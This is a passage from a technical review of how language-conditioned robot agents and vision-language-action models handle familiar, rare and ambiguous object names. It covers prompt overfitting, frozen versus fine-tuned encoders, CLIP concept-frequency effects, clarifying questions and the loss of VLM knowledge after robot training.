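This test required even less understanding of names than GLAM's. The task has only one food, so the agent never has to choose between foods and can repeat the routine it learned: go to the kitchen, pick up the food, open the microwave and put the food in. The same agent also succeeded every time at washing a plate and doing laundry, which follow similar routines. Tan and colleagues themselves use repeated strings in their prompts. They recommend mentioning the desired object in the description because language models tend to give higher probabilities to words that have already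 appeared.

Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, kept the names and changed the layout of the prompt. They presented the same information as a list, as a reordered list, between tags, and as prose. After PPO training on the first layout, success fell by over 30% with some of the others, in both BabyAI-Text and a text game about tidying a house. They call this prompt overfitting. It also affected LLaMA, whose success rate in the tidying game fell from 90% to between 72% and 79%.

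Together with GLAM's results, this suggests that the agents learn where in a familiar layout to look for matching words. They can handle a new name in the usual place, but may fail when a name appears elsewhere, even if they already know it.

Aissi and colleagues also compared the models' internal vectors. Two different situations written in the same layout had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, while the same situation written in two layouts averaged between 0.38 and 0.54, depending on the model. These figures were almost the same before reinforcement learning, so the training neither created nor removed the problem.

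As a remedy, Aissi and colleagues added a penalty to the PPO loss. The penalty is zero only when the vectors for one situation in two layouts are closer together, by a set margin, than the vectors for two different situations in one layout. On a fifth layout not used in training, the smallest model succeeded in 92% of episodes with the penalty, compared with 77% when trained on all four layouts without it. For two larger models, the penalty raised success from 80% to 86% and from 66% to 76%. Aissi and colleagues applied the penalty only to layouts, but a developer could also apply it to pairs of instructions that differ only in an object's name, such as "mug" and "cup".

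### A frozen language model with a camera

LLaRP's agent cannot match strings in this way because its observations are camera images. A frozen image encoder turns each image into a vector, and a small trained layer converts this into a vector the same size as LLaMA's word vectors. LLaMA then processes the words of the instruction followed by one vector for each image so far. A second trained network, the action head, converts LLaMA's output into probabilities for 70 skills. This design resembles a VLA, but the language model stays frozen and the agent learns from rewards. Wu and colleagues later used reinforcement learning to train a VLA itself.

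The skills have labels such as pick(apple), navigate(sofa) and open(fridge). When the agent selects a skill that is currently possible, the simulator carries it out instantly. For example, if the robot is near an accessible apple and its gripper is empty, pick(apple) moves the apple straight into the gripper. The tests therefore measure which object the agent chooses and how it searches, but not how well it grasps.

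Szot and colleagues trained LLaRP on 150,000 instructions for moving objects around simulated houses. They compared it with three other systems. The first encodes the instruction with a fine-tuned Flan-T5 encoder and chooses skills with an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information from step to step. The second has LLaRP's design but uses a smaller language model that starts from random weights. The third, ChatGPT, had no training on the task and received no images. It wrote a plan using a list of the possible objects and skills, and revised the plan when a skill failed.

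| Instructions | LLaRP | LSTM with Flan-T5 | LLaRP's design without pretraining | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used in training | 99% | 98% | 90% | 57% |
| Rephrased, with the same object names | 92% | 85% | 59% | 58% |
| "Novel objects" | 95% | 83% | 58% | 61% |
| Objects described by appearance | 26% | 6% | 3% | 24% |
| Situations that imply an object | 34% | 15% | 4% | 10% |

#### What "novel objects" means

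The five novel objects were a mug, an orange, a lid, a toy airplane and a wrench. Szot and colleagues removed them from the training instructions for picking up and placing a single object, then used them in test instructions of the same kind. It is unclear from their description whether other training instructions, such as those involving two objects, still mentioned them.

The design of the action head suggests that the training instructions included requests for a wrench. The head has 70 numbered outputs, one for each skill, and the label pick(wrench) is only for human readers. If no training instruction had included such a request, the agent would never have been rewarded for selecting that output and could not have learned that the word "wrench" refers to it. Pretraining could not supply this link, because LLaMA's training data contain nothing about how the skills are numbered.

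The version without pretraining succeeded with 58% of the novel-object instructions, almost the same as its 59% on rephrased ones. Its only source of language was the training instructions, so it probably learned the word "wrench" from them. The scores of 95% and 83% therefore seem to measure how well the agents handle a familiar name in an unfamiliar type of instruction, not how well they handle unseen names.

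#### Descriptions in place of names

The descriptions are a better test of how well the agents handle a new name for a familiar object. Each object had only one name in training, and the test instructions replaced it with a phrase such as "yellow round fruit" for a lemon. LLaRP succeeded with 26% of these instructions, compared with 6% for the LSTM agent. Pretraining therefore helped, but LLaRP still failed with most of the descriptions.

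The average may combine descriptions that usually work with others that hardly ever do. Szot and colleagues show LLaRP finding a banana described as a "yellow curved fruit", but report that it wandered aimlessly when given some other descriptions, including those of a lemon and a plum (a "purple fruit"). It could also infer that a loose screw calls for a screwdriver, but it never picked up the right object for playing a sport or cleaning up a spill.

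ChatGPT did almost as well as LLaRP on the descriptions, at 24%, even though it completed only 57% of the training instructions. It could write "lemon" in its plan, and the name then selected the right skill. LLaRP's action head has to learn to map LLaMA's internal vectors to numbered options, using only the names in its training instructions. Szot and colleagues acknowledge that training this head may make it harder to use what LLaMA learned in pretraining. The comparison is not conclusive, because ChatGPT is also a different language model. A larger, 13-billion-parameter LLaMA raised LLaRP's score on descriptions from 26% to 31% in a single run.

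An experiment with GLAM also suggests that a new action head can hinder a pretrained model. When Carta and colleagues replaced Flan-T5's word output with a new action head, the pretrained model took about 250,000 steps to overtake models that started with random weights. They suspect that Flan-T5's last layer stores information in a form suited to predicting words, which the new head must first learn to use. Scoring commands as words avoids this problem and also lets a policy score "pick up the kettle" when no training command mentioned a kettle.

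LLaRP's tests did not include ordinary synonyms such as "cup" for "mug". Both words are on its list of objects, with a separate skill for each, so an encoder that treats the two as near-equivalents could lead the robot to bring the wrong object.

### Frozen or fine-tuned?

LLaRP keeps LLaMA frozen because fine-tuning can damage a model's language abilities. A version that trained all of LLaMA's weights succeeded with 30% of the training instructions and only 1% of the new ones, but its training was so slow that it was stopped after 15 million steps. The frozen version needed 50 to 100 million steps to finish learning, so the comparison doesn't show that the other version would handle new instructions badly if its training were finished.

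With a frozen Flan-T5 encoder, the LSTM agent learned only the easy instructions, even after 200 million steps. When Szot and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder, the agent learned the harder ones too.

The difference between the two architectures could explain these opposite results. The LSTM agent receives the instruction as a single vector, taken from the encoder's output for the last token. An instruction to swap two objects involves two object names, two places and the relations between them. If the frozen encoder does not put all of this into that vector, the later layers cannot recover it. Fine-tuning can teach the encoder to include what the task needs.

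In LLaRP, LLaMA's attention layers can draw on any word of the instruction each time a new image arrives during an episode. The trained input layer only has to turn images into vectors that these layers can use, so the language model may not need to change.

A third result fits this explanation. When Szot and colleagues gave an LSTM a single vector condensed from the outputs of a frozen LLaMA, it succeeded with 31% of the training instructions and 2% of the new ones, although LLaRP used the same frozen model successfully. They suggest another possible reason for the LSTM's poor results, which is that LLaMA was not trained as an encoder. A single vector can still be enough for simple instructions, such as the short templates on which BERT with mean pooling did well.

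TWOSOME's adapters are a compromise between freezing and full fine-tuning, and training them did little damage to LLaMA's general abilities. Its scores on three general language benchmarks stayed the same or rose by 0.01. On a fourth, a broad test of knowledge, its score fell from 0.33 to 0.32 after training on the pancake task and to 0.30 after training on a task about watching television. But a model can keep its general knowledge of the word "cup" and still fail to use it when choosing an action, and the pancake test could not detect this.

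## Rare and ambiguous names

Most of the failures described so far came from how a policy used a name that its encoder had learned well. The encoder itself may have learned little about a rare name. Developers can check for this by testing the encoder alone before they train a policy.

### Rare words in text

BERT has a single token for "bicycle" but splits "unicycle" into "un", "ic", "y" and "cle", none of which relates to wheels. Training adjusts the vector for "un" whenever that token appears in any word, so the vector is well trained but carries almost no information about unicycles. BERT's deeper layers have to learn what the four fragments mean together, and they can learn this only from sentences that contain "unicycle". Some words, such as "salsify", have no meaningful parts to split into.

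In *Rare Words*, Schick and Schütze (2019) tested what BERT had learned by having it complete sentences such as "A kumquat is a ___". Its most probable words were "lime", "lemon" and "fruit" for "lime", but "noun", "horse" and "dog" for "kumquat". The researchers grouped thousands of words by how often they occur in a Wikipedia sample of just under a billion words, and scored each word as 1 divided by the rank of BERT's first correct answer. When BERT had to name a word's category, the average score was 0.42 for words with at least 100 occurrences, 0.33 for those with 10 to 99, and 0.28 for rarer ones.

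BERT also had to name similar things, such as "pizza" for "samosa". This is closer to what an agent needs when it has trained on one name and receives another. BERT did much better with words that occurred more than 256 times, and its top 16 guesses included a correct answer for over half of them. The true threshold is probably higher, because BERT's training text was more than three times as large as the sample used to count the words.

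Their remedy gives each rare word a single new input vector, using a method from their earlier paper, *Attentive Mimicking* (2019). A small network learns to reproduce the vectors of frequent words from their spelling and from sentences that contain them, and can then produce vectors for rare words in the same way. On the similar-things test, the score rose from 0.15 to 0.21 for the rarest words but fell from 0.29 to 0.26 for frequent ones, so it makes sense to replace only the rare words' vectors. BERT's weights don't change, so the method would also suit an agent with a frozen encoder.

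Rarity still affects newer language models, though unevenly. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) reports that small models trained on 10 to 100 million words perform much worse on rare words than on frequent ones. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that use common, rare or very rare words. The average accuracy of seven models fell from 80.4% with common words to 65.8% with very rare ones on one type of passive sentence, but stayed at about 74% on sentences with causative verbs. Because *FreqBLiMP* tests grammar, it doesn't show whether the models know what the rare words mean.

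### Counting names in captions

How well a CLIP-style encoder handles a name depends on how many training images came with it. OpenAI limited the number of pairs for each of its search phrases, but many phrases probably fell far short of that limit. In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) examined the figures for MetaCLIP, a later model whose developers collected data in the same way. Its phrases averaged about 1,200 pairs each, but more than half, including "poke bonnet", had fewer than 50.

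Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in collections of 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs. The concepts were mostly class names and nouns from standard tests. They counted a pair only if its caption contained the word for the concept and an automatic tagger found the object in its image. Captions alone can mislead because they don't always match their images. In YFCC-15M, a collection of Flickr photos, the image and caption had no concept in common in 36% of pairs.

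"No 'Zero-Shot' Without Exponential Data" compared how often a concept appeared in a training collection with how accurately CLIP models trained on that collection recognized it. Accuracy rose by roughly the same number of points each time the count grew tenfold, which is called a log-linear relation. The relation held after the 50 million training pairs most similar to the test images were removed, and also for models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions. The paper also tested 40 CLIP models on 130,000 pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake. All of them did worse on these pictures than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points.

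Parashar and colleagues counted only captions, but they included captions that used a synonym for the name. ChatGPT listed the synonyms, and another language model, Llama 2, discarded captions in which the word meant something else, such as "tiger shark" for "tiger". They defined rare names as the least frequent fifth in each test. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of two CLIP models of the same size, one trained on 400 million pairs and the other on about two billion. The last column is for a remedy described below.

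| Training pairs | Test | Other names | Rare names | Rare names, replaced by common synonyms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 million | ImageNet | 64.8 | 55.2 | 56.2 |
| 400 million | Average of nine tests | 65.7 | 52.5 | 56.9 |
| 2 billion | ImageNet | 68.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 |
| 2 billion | Average of nine tests | 68.6 | 58.4 | 61.8 |

Some of the gap may come from the objects rather than their names. Many rare names in these tests belong to species that are hard to tell apart, such as the night snake, which CLIP recognised less than 10% of the time. But a rare kitchen tool might look nothing like the other objects on the table.

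### A name a hundred times rarer

If f is the number of training pairs that show and name an object, the log-linear relation is

accuracy = a + b · log₁₀ f

where b is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase. A name a hundred times rarer than another therefore scores 2b points lower, whether the counts are 1,000,000 and 10,000 or 10,000 and 100.

Suppose b is 10 and CLIP recognises an object with 1,000,000 training pairs 80% of the time. By the formula, it would recognise an object with 10,000 pairs 60% of the time and one with 100 pairs 40% of the time. Another 10,000 pairs would double the count for the object with 10,000 and raise its accuracy by 3 percentage points, but would add only 0.04 points for the most common object. New data therefore helps most when it shows rare objects, but raising the object with 10,000 pairs to 80% would still take 990,000 more.

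The relation describes averages over many concepts, and individual names can lie well above or below the line. It also describes differences between names within one trained model, so it does not directly predict the effect of a larger dataset. If every count grew fivefold, the formula would add 7 points to every name's score and leave the gap unchanged. But in Parashar and colleagues' results, the model with five times as much data had a smaller gap on ImageNet (7.0 points instead of 9.6), possibly because common names have less room to improve.

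An agent's task is also easier than these tests, because it has to match a name to one of the few objects in front of it rather than choose among 1,000 names. A weak vector for "kumquat" may be good enough for the agent to pick the fruit over a mug and a toy train, but not over an orange.

### Replacing a rare name with a common one

An object with a rare name may also have a more common one that the encoder learned better. "ATM" appears ten times as often as "cash machine" in LAION, the collection that Parashar and colleagues searched. They therefore replaced each name with its most frequent synonym before encoding it. ChatGPT suggested the synonyms, but some were ambiguous. "Big cat", its suggestion for "tiger", could also match a tabby, so they used CLIP's text encoder to remove synonyms that were closer to another name on the list than to the original.

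Across eight tests, the replacement raised average accuracy from 62.6% to 66.0%. The gain was 8.6 points for flowers but only 0.7 for ImageNet, whose names OpenAI had already edited by hand. As the table shows, with the smaller training set, accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 points for rare names and 2.1 points for the others. The images and the model stayed the same, so the gain must come from the change in names.

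Such a replacement doesn't require retraining the agent, since a language model can rewrite the instruction before the encoder receives it. But a name from the policy's training instructions may work better than the one most common on the web, because the policy was trained to act on it. Parashar and colleagues tested only recognition and image generation, and there seems to be no published measurement of how the replacement affects an agent's success.

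### Whether newer encoders have closed the gap

The gap is smaller in larger models. Among the bigger models that Udandarao and colleagues tested, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts. More data also helps. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that training on 100 billion examples brought little improvement on many common tests but larger gains on tests of cultural diversity, which include many rare concepts (*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, 2025).

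*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) again finds the relation between concept frequency and accuracy in newly trained encoders, using counts from LAION-400M. The paper also proposes a training method that shows the encoder rare concepts more often. With half as many training samples as a standard model, the encoder did better on rare names and almost as well on common ones.

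Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, tested 37 CLIP-style encoders released between 2021 and 2025 on 560 unusual or difficult phrases. They counted a phrase as recognised if its similarity to the picture exceeded a threshold, which they set for each encoder using four standard image collections, including pet photos and handwritten digits. Average recognition rose from 61.6% for the 2021 models to 72.5% for the 2025 models, though the 2024 models scored higher, at 74.6%. On a harder subset, the average rose from 22.8% to 52.4%, but this exaggerates the improvement because Luo and colleagues had chosen the subset's pictures for their low scores with one of the 2021 models.

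An encoder's training data seems to matter more than its release year. Of two 2023 versions of MetaCLIP with the same architecture, the one trained on 400 million pairs scored 62.6% and the one trained on a fuller web crawl scored 79.0%. Recognition of culturally specific concepts was 11.6 points lower in the 2025 models than in those from 2021, though the 2025 group contains only one family of encoders, SigLIP 2. Wang and colleagues warn that filtering web data for quality can remove such concepts. Luo and colleagues did not count how often the phrases occur in training data, so their results show which concepts are hard but not how much of the difficulty comes from rarity.

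There is less evidence for large vision-language models that produce text. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) links the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL on different emotions to how often the words for them appear in Google Books, but it does not cover object names. Outsiders cannot repeat the counts of Udandarao and colleagues for the leading models of late 2026, because the developers keep the training data private.

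Even a common name can fail in an unusual setting. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how much more often two words x and y occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

On photos edited to contain pairs of objects with different values of this measure, CLIP's accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the measure. A kettle on a bed may therefore be harder for CLIP to recognise than a kettle on a stove, however often "kettle" appears in captions.

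### Rare names in an acting agent

No one appears to have published a study that counts how often object names occur in an encoder's pretraining data and compares those counts with an agent's success or a reward model's accuracy. The closest test is in *IMPRINT* (2026), a navigation study in which Akkara, Ziliotto and colleagues gave agents very specific names, including product names like "IKEA Markus chair". They assumed that such names are rare in pretraining data but did not count them.

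The specific names came from 1,000 episodes in simulated homes, covering 559 kinds of object. As a comparison, the same agents searched for more ordinary variants of common objects, such as "computer desk", in another benchmark. ZSON receives the name's vector directly, while VLFM and OneMap compare the name with a map they build as they explore. Akkara and colleagues also tried adding web-search pictures of the object to the query. The table gives success rates in percent.

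| Agent | Ordinary variants, name only | Ordinary variants, with web pictures | Specific names, name only | Specific names, with web pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZSON | 20.3 | 21.3 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| VLFM | 23.8 | 27.2 | 12.7 | 13.9 |
| OneMap | 11.3 | 13.0 | 6.6 | 7.1 |

When agents were given only names, the specific ones roughly halved the success of VLFM and OneMap and cut ZSON's by more than two thirds. Rarity may be one cause, but the two benchmarks also use different homes, and the specific names often require the agent to pick out one chair among several kinds. *MV-RAG* (2025), a paper on generating 3D objects, reports that CLIP gives a detailed rare name and its general class almost the same similarity score. An agent whose encoder barely distinguishes "Kai Ken dog" from "dog" will do well when one dog is in view but can only guess when there are two.

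Web pictures show what an object looks like when its name doesn't convey this. When agents had to explore and confirm the object with a separate detector, using pictures raised success with specific names by only about 1 point for VLFM and half a point for OneMap. The detector still received only the name, and giving OneMap's detector the pictures too raised success to 11.8%. The pictures helped more when Akkara and colleagues gave the agent a complete map and scored only its best guess at the object's location. In that test, success with specific names rose by 2 to 3 points with the encoders of VLFM and OneMap, and from 2.2% to 16.5% with SigLIP, an encoder that none of the three agents uses.

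### Words with several meanings

A common word can have a rare meaning. "Mouse" appears in many captions, but few may refer to the kind of toy mouse that a user wants put back in the cat's basket. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine. An encoder that receives only "the mouse" has no context for choosing a sense, so its vector reflects the mix of pictures paired with the word in training.

Raganato, Calixto and colleagues organised a competition on this problem, described in *SemEval-2023 Task 1* (2023). A system receives an ambiguous word with very little context and must choose the matching picture from ten, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. For "bank erosion", the correct picture shows a riverbank rather than a piggy bank. The competition received 96 submissions, and Raganato and colleagues report that 40 systems beat a version of CLIP with no extra training. The best system for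 English chose correctly 84% of the time, according to *Visual Word Sense Disambiguation with CLIP through Dual-Channel Text Prompting* (2026). It used large dictionaries of word senses and searched external image collections.

*HKUST at SemEval-2023 Task 1* (2023), a report from one of the teams, notes that these inputs have only two or three words, while CLIP's training captions are usually longer. Spelling out the sense can help, as in "a photo of a bat used in sports" and "a bat hanging upside down", examples from *Bridging Lexical Ambiguity and Vision* (2026), a review of the field. But *OPI at SemEval 2023 Task 1* (2023), from another team, found that CLIP leans towards a word's more common sense and sometimes still chooses it when extra phrases point to the other one. CLIP also gave high scores to pictures with the word written in them. That could help with labelled groceries, but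 a mug printed with "tea" might outscore a box of tea bags.

Commands to robots often contain even less context than the competition's phrases. The verb shows which sense is meant in "plug in the mouse" and "feed the mouse", but not in "bring me the mouse". MOO sends only the object's name to its vision-language model, so even a helpful verb would be lost. A robot can still choose correctly if only one kind of mouse is present. On a desk with a computer mouse and a stapler, the picture of the mouse will probably match the word better, whichever sense dominates the word's vector. The risk is greater for an agent searching a whole house, because it may come across the wrong kind of mouse first.

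Regional names are both rare and ambiguous. *DialectGen* (2025) tests image and video generators on words from six English dialects, including "loo" in British English and "kicks", meaning shoes, in African American English. "Kicks" is a common word, but it usually doesn't refer to shoes. A language model that knows the dialect could replace it with "sneakers". Product names are harder to replace. "Office chair" is a more common name than "Markus chair", but it doesn't identify which office chair the user wants.

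### When several objects fit the name

"Bring me the toy" is ambiguous in a different way if there are three toys on the floor. Even if an encoder represents "toy" perfectly, the robot can't tell from the instruction which one the user wants. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) distinguishes this from cases where the camera has not captured enough. A robot can resolve those cases by looking from another angle, but only the user can supply a missing preference. The paper's system therefore chooses at each step between taking another picture, asking the user and committing to an object.

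Most robot policies cannot ask the user to clarify an instruction. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) notes that existing VLAs typically fail when a user says "Give me the mug" and there are several mugs, because they go straight from instruction to action. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) is a benchmark for ambiguous instructions like this one and for instructions that name an absent object. If a user says "pick up the red mug" and there is no red mug on the table, a good response is to tell them so.

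*Take That for Me* (2025) describes two earlier methods that use a language model to decide when to ask the user a question. KnowNo asks when it is uncertain which action to plan. CLARA first separates clear commands from ambiguous or impossible ones, then asks a question if the command is ambiguous. An agent can also learn when to ask through reinforcement learning. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025), an agent searches a simulated home for a particular cup, identified in the instruction only as "the cup", and learns to ask as few questions as possible. A language model with full information about the scene simulates the user.

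A common way to choose a question is by its expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the target. If a table holds two red mugs, a blue one and a green one, all equally likely to be the target, the uncertainty is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Asking for the colour leaves two candidates (1 bit) half the time and one candidate (0 bits) otherwise, so the expected gain is 1.5 bits. Asking "Is it the blue one?" has an expected gain of only about 0.8 bits. If each mug had a different manufacturer, asking for the manufacturer would gain the full 2 bits, but most people would not know the answer.

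Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, object to choosing questions by information gain alone because questions that are hard to answer lead to wrong or uncertain replies, and then to more questions. Their system uses a vision-language model to list the visible attributes of each candidate, and weighs how easily a person could answer a question against how well it separates the candidates. Tests with a simulated user who has perfect knowledge would not expose the problem of hard questions.

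*OntoPlan* (2026), a system for planning robot tasks, tests how much the user's answer matters by comparing real answers with a fixed automatic reply on ten ambiguous instructions. In at least three, the robot reached the goal only with a real answer. One instruction was to put the coffee cups back where they had originally been, and the robot succeeded once the user said this was the kitchen. With "the new juice we bought yesterday", it reached the goal under both conditions, so a real answer is not always necessary.

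Asking the user could also help with rare names, since the user might reply with a more common word. A reply that only describes the object may not be enough, because LLaRP had trouble with phrases such as "yellow round fruit". The system also has to detect when it needs help. If it asked only when two objects had nearly equal scores, it would miss the cases in which a poorly learned vector gives the wrong object a much higher score.

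## Frozen, fine-tuned and co-trained encoders compared

An encoder may lose a name it learned in pretraining when developers train it on robot actions. The risk is greatest in VLAs, where this training usually also updates the network that processes the instruction. Hill and colleagues avoided the risk by freezing BERT, and Szot and colleagues by freezing LLaMA, but a frozen network can't adapt to the robot's task. Most recent methods fall between freezing everything and fine-tuning everything.

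### How training on actions can damage word knowledge

All words pass through the same weights, so training on one word changes the output for others. Suppose one layer of the encoder multiplies a word's vector x by a weight matrix W. A training step on "mug" changes W by −η g x_mugᵀ, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The output for any other word x then changes by

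Δ(Wx) = −η g (x_mug · x)

In the invented example from the first section, "mug" was (1, 0), "cup" was (0.9, 0.3) and "kettle" was (0.8, 0.1). The outputs for "cup" and "kettle" therefore change 0.9 and 0.8 times as much as the output for "mug". This is useful for "cup", because the arm should treat a cup much like a mug, but harmful for "kettle", because the arm learns to treat a kettle like a mug too. In pretraining, captions about kettles would correct the error, but robot data without kettles cannot. Real encoders have many layers, so the effect on any particular word is harder to predict.

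Robot data also give a policy little reason to read the instruction because, as Jiang and colleagues explained, the image alone often identifies the target. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, use an inequality that limits how much the instruction can then add. For an action a, an image v and an instruction ℓ, with H as entropy, a measure of uncertainty, it is

H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

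The instruction cannot reduce uncertainty about the action by more than the uncertainty about the instruction itself for someone who sees only the image. If each scene always comes with the same instruction, this limit is zero, and reading the words cannot improve the policy's predictions. If a scene comes with ten equally likely instructions, the limit is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, trained a small policy with and without instructions. The ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal share a scene, and removing the instruction cut success from 95.8% to 9.2%, about what a policy would get by choosing a task at random. In RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, each scene identifies its task, and removing the instruction raised success from 75.8% to 78.5%.

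Xu and colleagues argue that a VLA's action module makes the problem worse. Many VLAs attach a new module to a pretrained VLM to produce smooth, continuous movements. The module starts from random weights and soon learns to predict movements from the image alone. Its gradients flow back into the VLM and change how the VLM processes language, without making the policy better at following instructions.

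RT-2, an early VLA from 2023, had no separate action module and produced movements as tokens, the way a VLM produces words. Its developers used co-training, fine-tuning the VLM on ordinary image-text data and robot demonstrations together. ByteDance Seed's *GR-3 Technical Report* (2025) credits RT-2 with showing that this mixture significantly improves generalization. In the example above, co-training would keep supplying captions about kettles while the robot practised with mugs. Newer systems have replaced RT-2, but many still use co-training.

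### Measuring what is lost

Act2Answer, a test by Kachaev and colleagues, measures how much of a VLM's knowledge a VLA can still act on. A robot places a cube on one of two pictures, following an instruction such as "Put the cube on the picture of sheep". The 1,720 questions come from existing tests for VLMs and cover 12 categories. Each question appears twice, with the pictures swapped, so a policy gains nothing by always choosing the same side. Most categories have 300 episodes, too few to distinguish scores between about 44% and 56% from guessing.

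The table gives the percentage of correct answers in four categories and the average over all 12. Prismatic, the VLM that OpenVLA was built from, answered in text.

| Model | Image-text data in robot training | Colour | Shape | Living things | Celebrities | Average of 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prismatic (VLM) | – | 96 | 85 | 82 | 99 | 77.5 |
| OpenVLA | little or none | 89 | 64 | 52 | 50 | 53.3 |
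| π0 | little or none | 86 | 49 | 45 | 38 | 50.4 |
| SpatialVLA | little or none | 87 | 83 | 49 | 55 | 55.8 |
| InternVLA-M1 | yes | 90 | 66 | 58 | 52 | 55.7 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 | yes | 91 | 82 | 56 | 68 | 61.8 |
| Magma | yes | 89 | 81 | 77 | 94 | 72.3 |

All six VLAs did well on colour, and most did better than chance on shape. On the other categories, most were close to chance. The exception was Magma, which recognised celebrities and living things, read clocks and identified traffic signs, though it was at chance on counting and below chance on symmetry.

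The living-things category is the closest to a test of unseen object names, since many of its questions ask for a particular animal or plant. Prismatic answered 82% of the category's questions correctly and OpenVLA 52%.

Kachaev and colleagues report that the original VLMs outscore their VLAs by roughly 20 to 40 points in most categories. Between Prismatic and OpenVLA, the gap averages 24 points and ranges from 4 on counting to 49 on celebrities. Difficulty moving the cube, rather than lost knowledge, probably explains at most a small part of this gap, because OpenVLA was only 7 points behind on colour, which requires the same movement. The wording of the question also affects some VLMs. Qwen2.5-VL fell from 100% to 73% on celebrities when the question was worded as a command to place the cube, while three others scored 100%.

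Comparing π0 with its source VLM, PaliGemma, doesn't show how much π0 lost. PaliGemma scored between 47% and 53% in every category, even colour, where π0 scored 86%. But PaliGemma can answer questions about images. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 53.8% on VQAv2, a standard question-answering test. The most likely explanation for its low scores in Kachaev and colleagues' test is that it could not handle the format of the questions.

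Co-training may explain some of the differences between the VLAs. Two of the three that used image-text data had the best averages, but the third, InternVLA-M1, did no better than SpatialVLA, which was trained almost entirely on robot data. The models also differ in their source VLMs and robot data.

#### After further fine-tuning

Kachaev and colleagues then fine-tuned OpenVLA on a small set of pick-and-place tasks. Its average fell from 53.3% to 47.2% after supervised training on demonstrations, and to 52.3% after reinforcement learning.

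Most of the larger drop probably comes from something other than forgetting. OpenVLA was already performing at chance in ten of the 12 categories, so it had no usable knowledge to lose there. Its average in those ten still fell from 48.7% to 43.1%, which is below chance, probably because more of the cubes landed on neither picture. The drops of 7 points on colour and 11 on shape may partly have the same cause.

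#### Knowledge that does not reach the arm

A VLA may choose the wrong action even when its internal vectors still contain the information needed to choose correctly. To test for this, Kachaev and colleagues trained a probe for each layer, a simple linear classifier that predicts the correct picture from that layer's vectors. Across questions about attributes, states, emotions and counting, OpenVLA's actions were right 49% of the time, while the best probe in its VLM layers was right 68.7% of the time.

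Probe accuracy tended to peak in the middle layers and decline towards the layers that produce the action. In π0, the best probe scored 65.0% in the VLM and 55.4% in the action module. Chance is 50%, so the action module's margin above chance was only about a third of the VLM's. Magma's corresponding scores were 75.2% and 72.6%, so most of the margin remained.

The probes overstate what a policy could use, because they were trained on correct answers that the policy never received, and picking the best of many layers raises their scores somewhat by chance. Even so, the results suggest that preserving what the VLM represents may not be enough, because the action module also has to learn to use it.

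### Freezing part of the network

In *MAPS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) froze different parts of MiniVLA-OFT, a small VLA with two image encoders and a half-billion-parameter language model. The encoders are SigLIP, which learned from images and text, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. The researchers trained the VLA on four simulated tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, then tested it with new objects from familiar categories and with new kinds of object. The table gives success rates in percent.

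| Frozen part | Trained tasks | New object, familiar category | New category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.5 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Both image encoders | 20.0 | 13.3 | 10.7 |
| DINOv2 | 30.5 | 51.3 | 11.3 |
| SigLIP | 31.0 | 35.3 | 22.7 |
| Language model | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| All three | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

MiniVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, could not learn even the tasks it was trained on when its language model was frozen. LLaRP worked with a frozen language model, but it only had to choose among 70 ready-made skills, while MiniVLA-OFT had to produce the movements itself.

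Huang and colleagues conclude that preserving DINOv2 matters more than preserving SigLIP, because freezing DINOv2 gave the higher average on their generalization tests. For new categories, however, freezing SigLIP worked twice as well. SigLIP may hold the link between words and images that a new object requires, but this is at best a partial explanation, because freezing both encoders should also have protected that link and scored only 10.7%.

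The effect of freezing also depends on the model and the benchmark. MiniVLA-OFT completed none of its trained tasks when only the early layers of its language model were frozen. Another small VLA, VLA-Adapter, succeeded on 91% of its trained LIBERO tasks with its early language layers frozen, compared with 83% after full fine-tuning.

#### The cost to control

Chen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against freezing an image encoder. Their policy has only 49 million parameters and no VLM. It succeeded in 97.0% of LIBERO episodes with a fine-tuned DINOv2 encoder and 77.2% with the same encoder frozen. With an encoder trained from random weights along with the rest of the policy, it did about as well as with the frozen one, succeeding in 78.1% of episodes.

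A probe that predicted the robot's movements from the visual features explained 81% of the variation with the fine-tuned encoder and 24% with the frozen one. The frozen features must therefore have lacked much of the detail needed to control the arm.

This evidence concerns control rather than unfamiliar object names, because DINOv2 has no text encoder and the LIBERO evaluation used tasks the policy had trained on. Even if freezing an image encoder preserves what it learned about kettles in pretraining, the robot may still fail to grasp them.

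#### A frozen encoder beside a trained one

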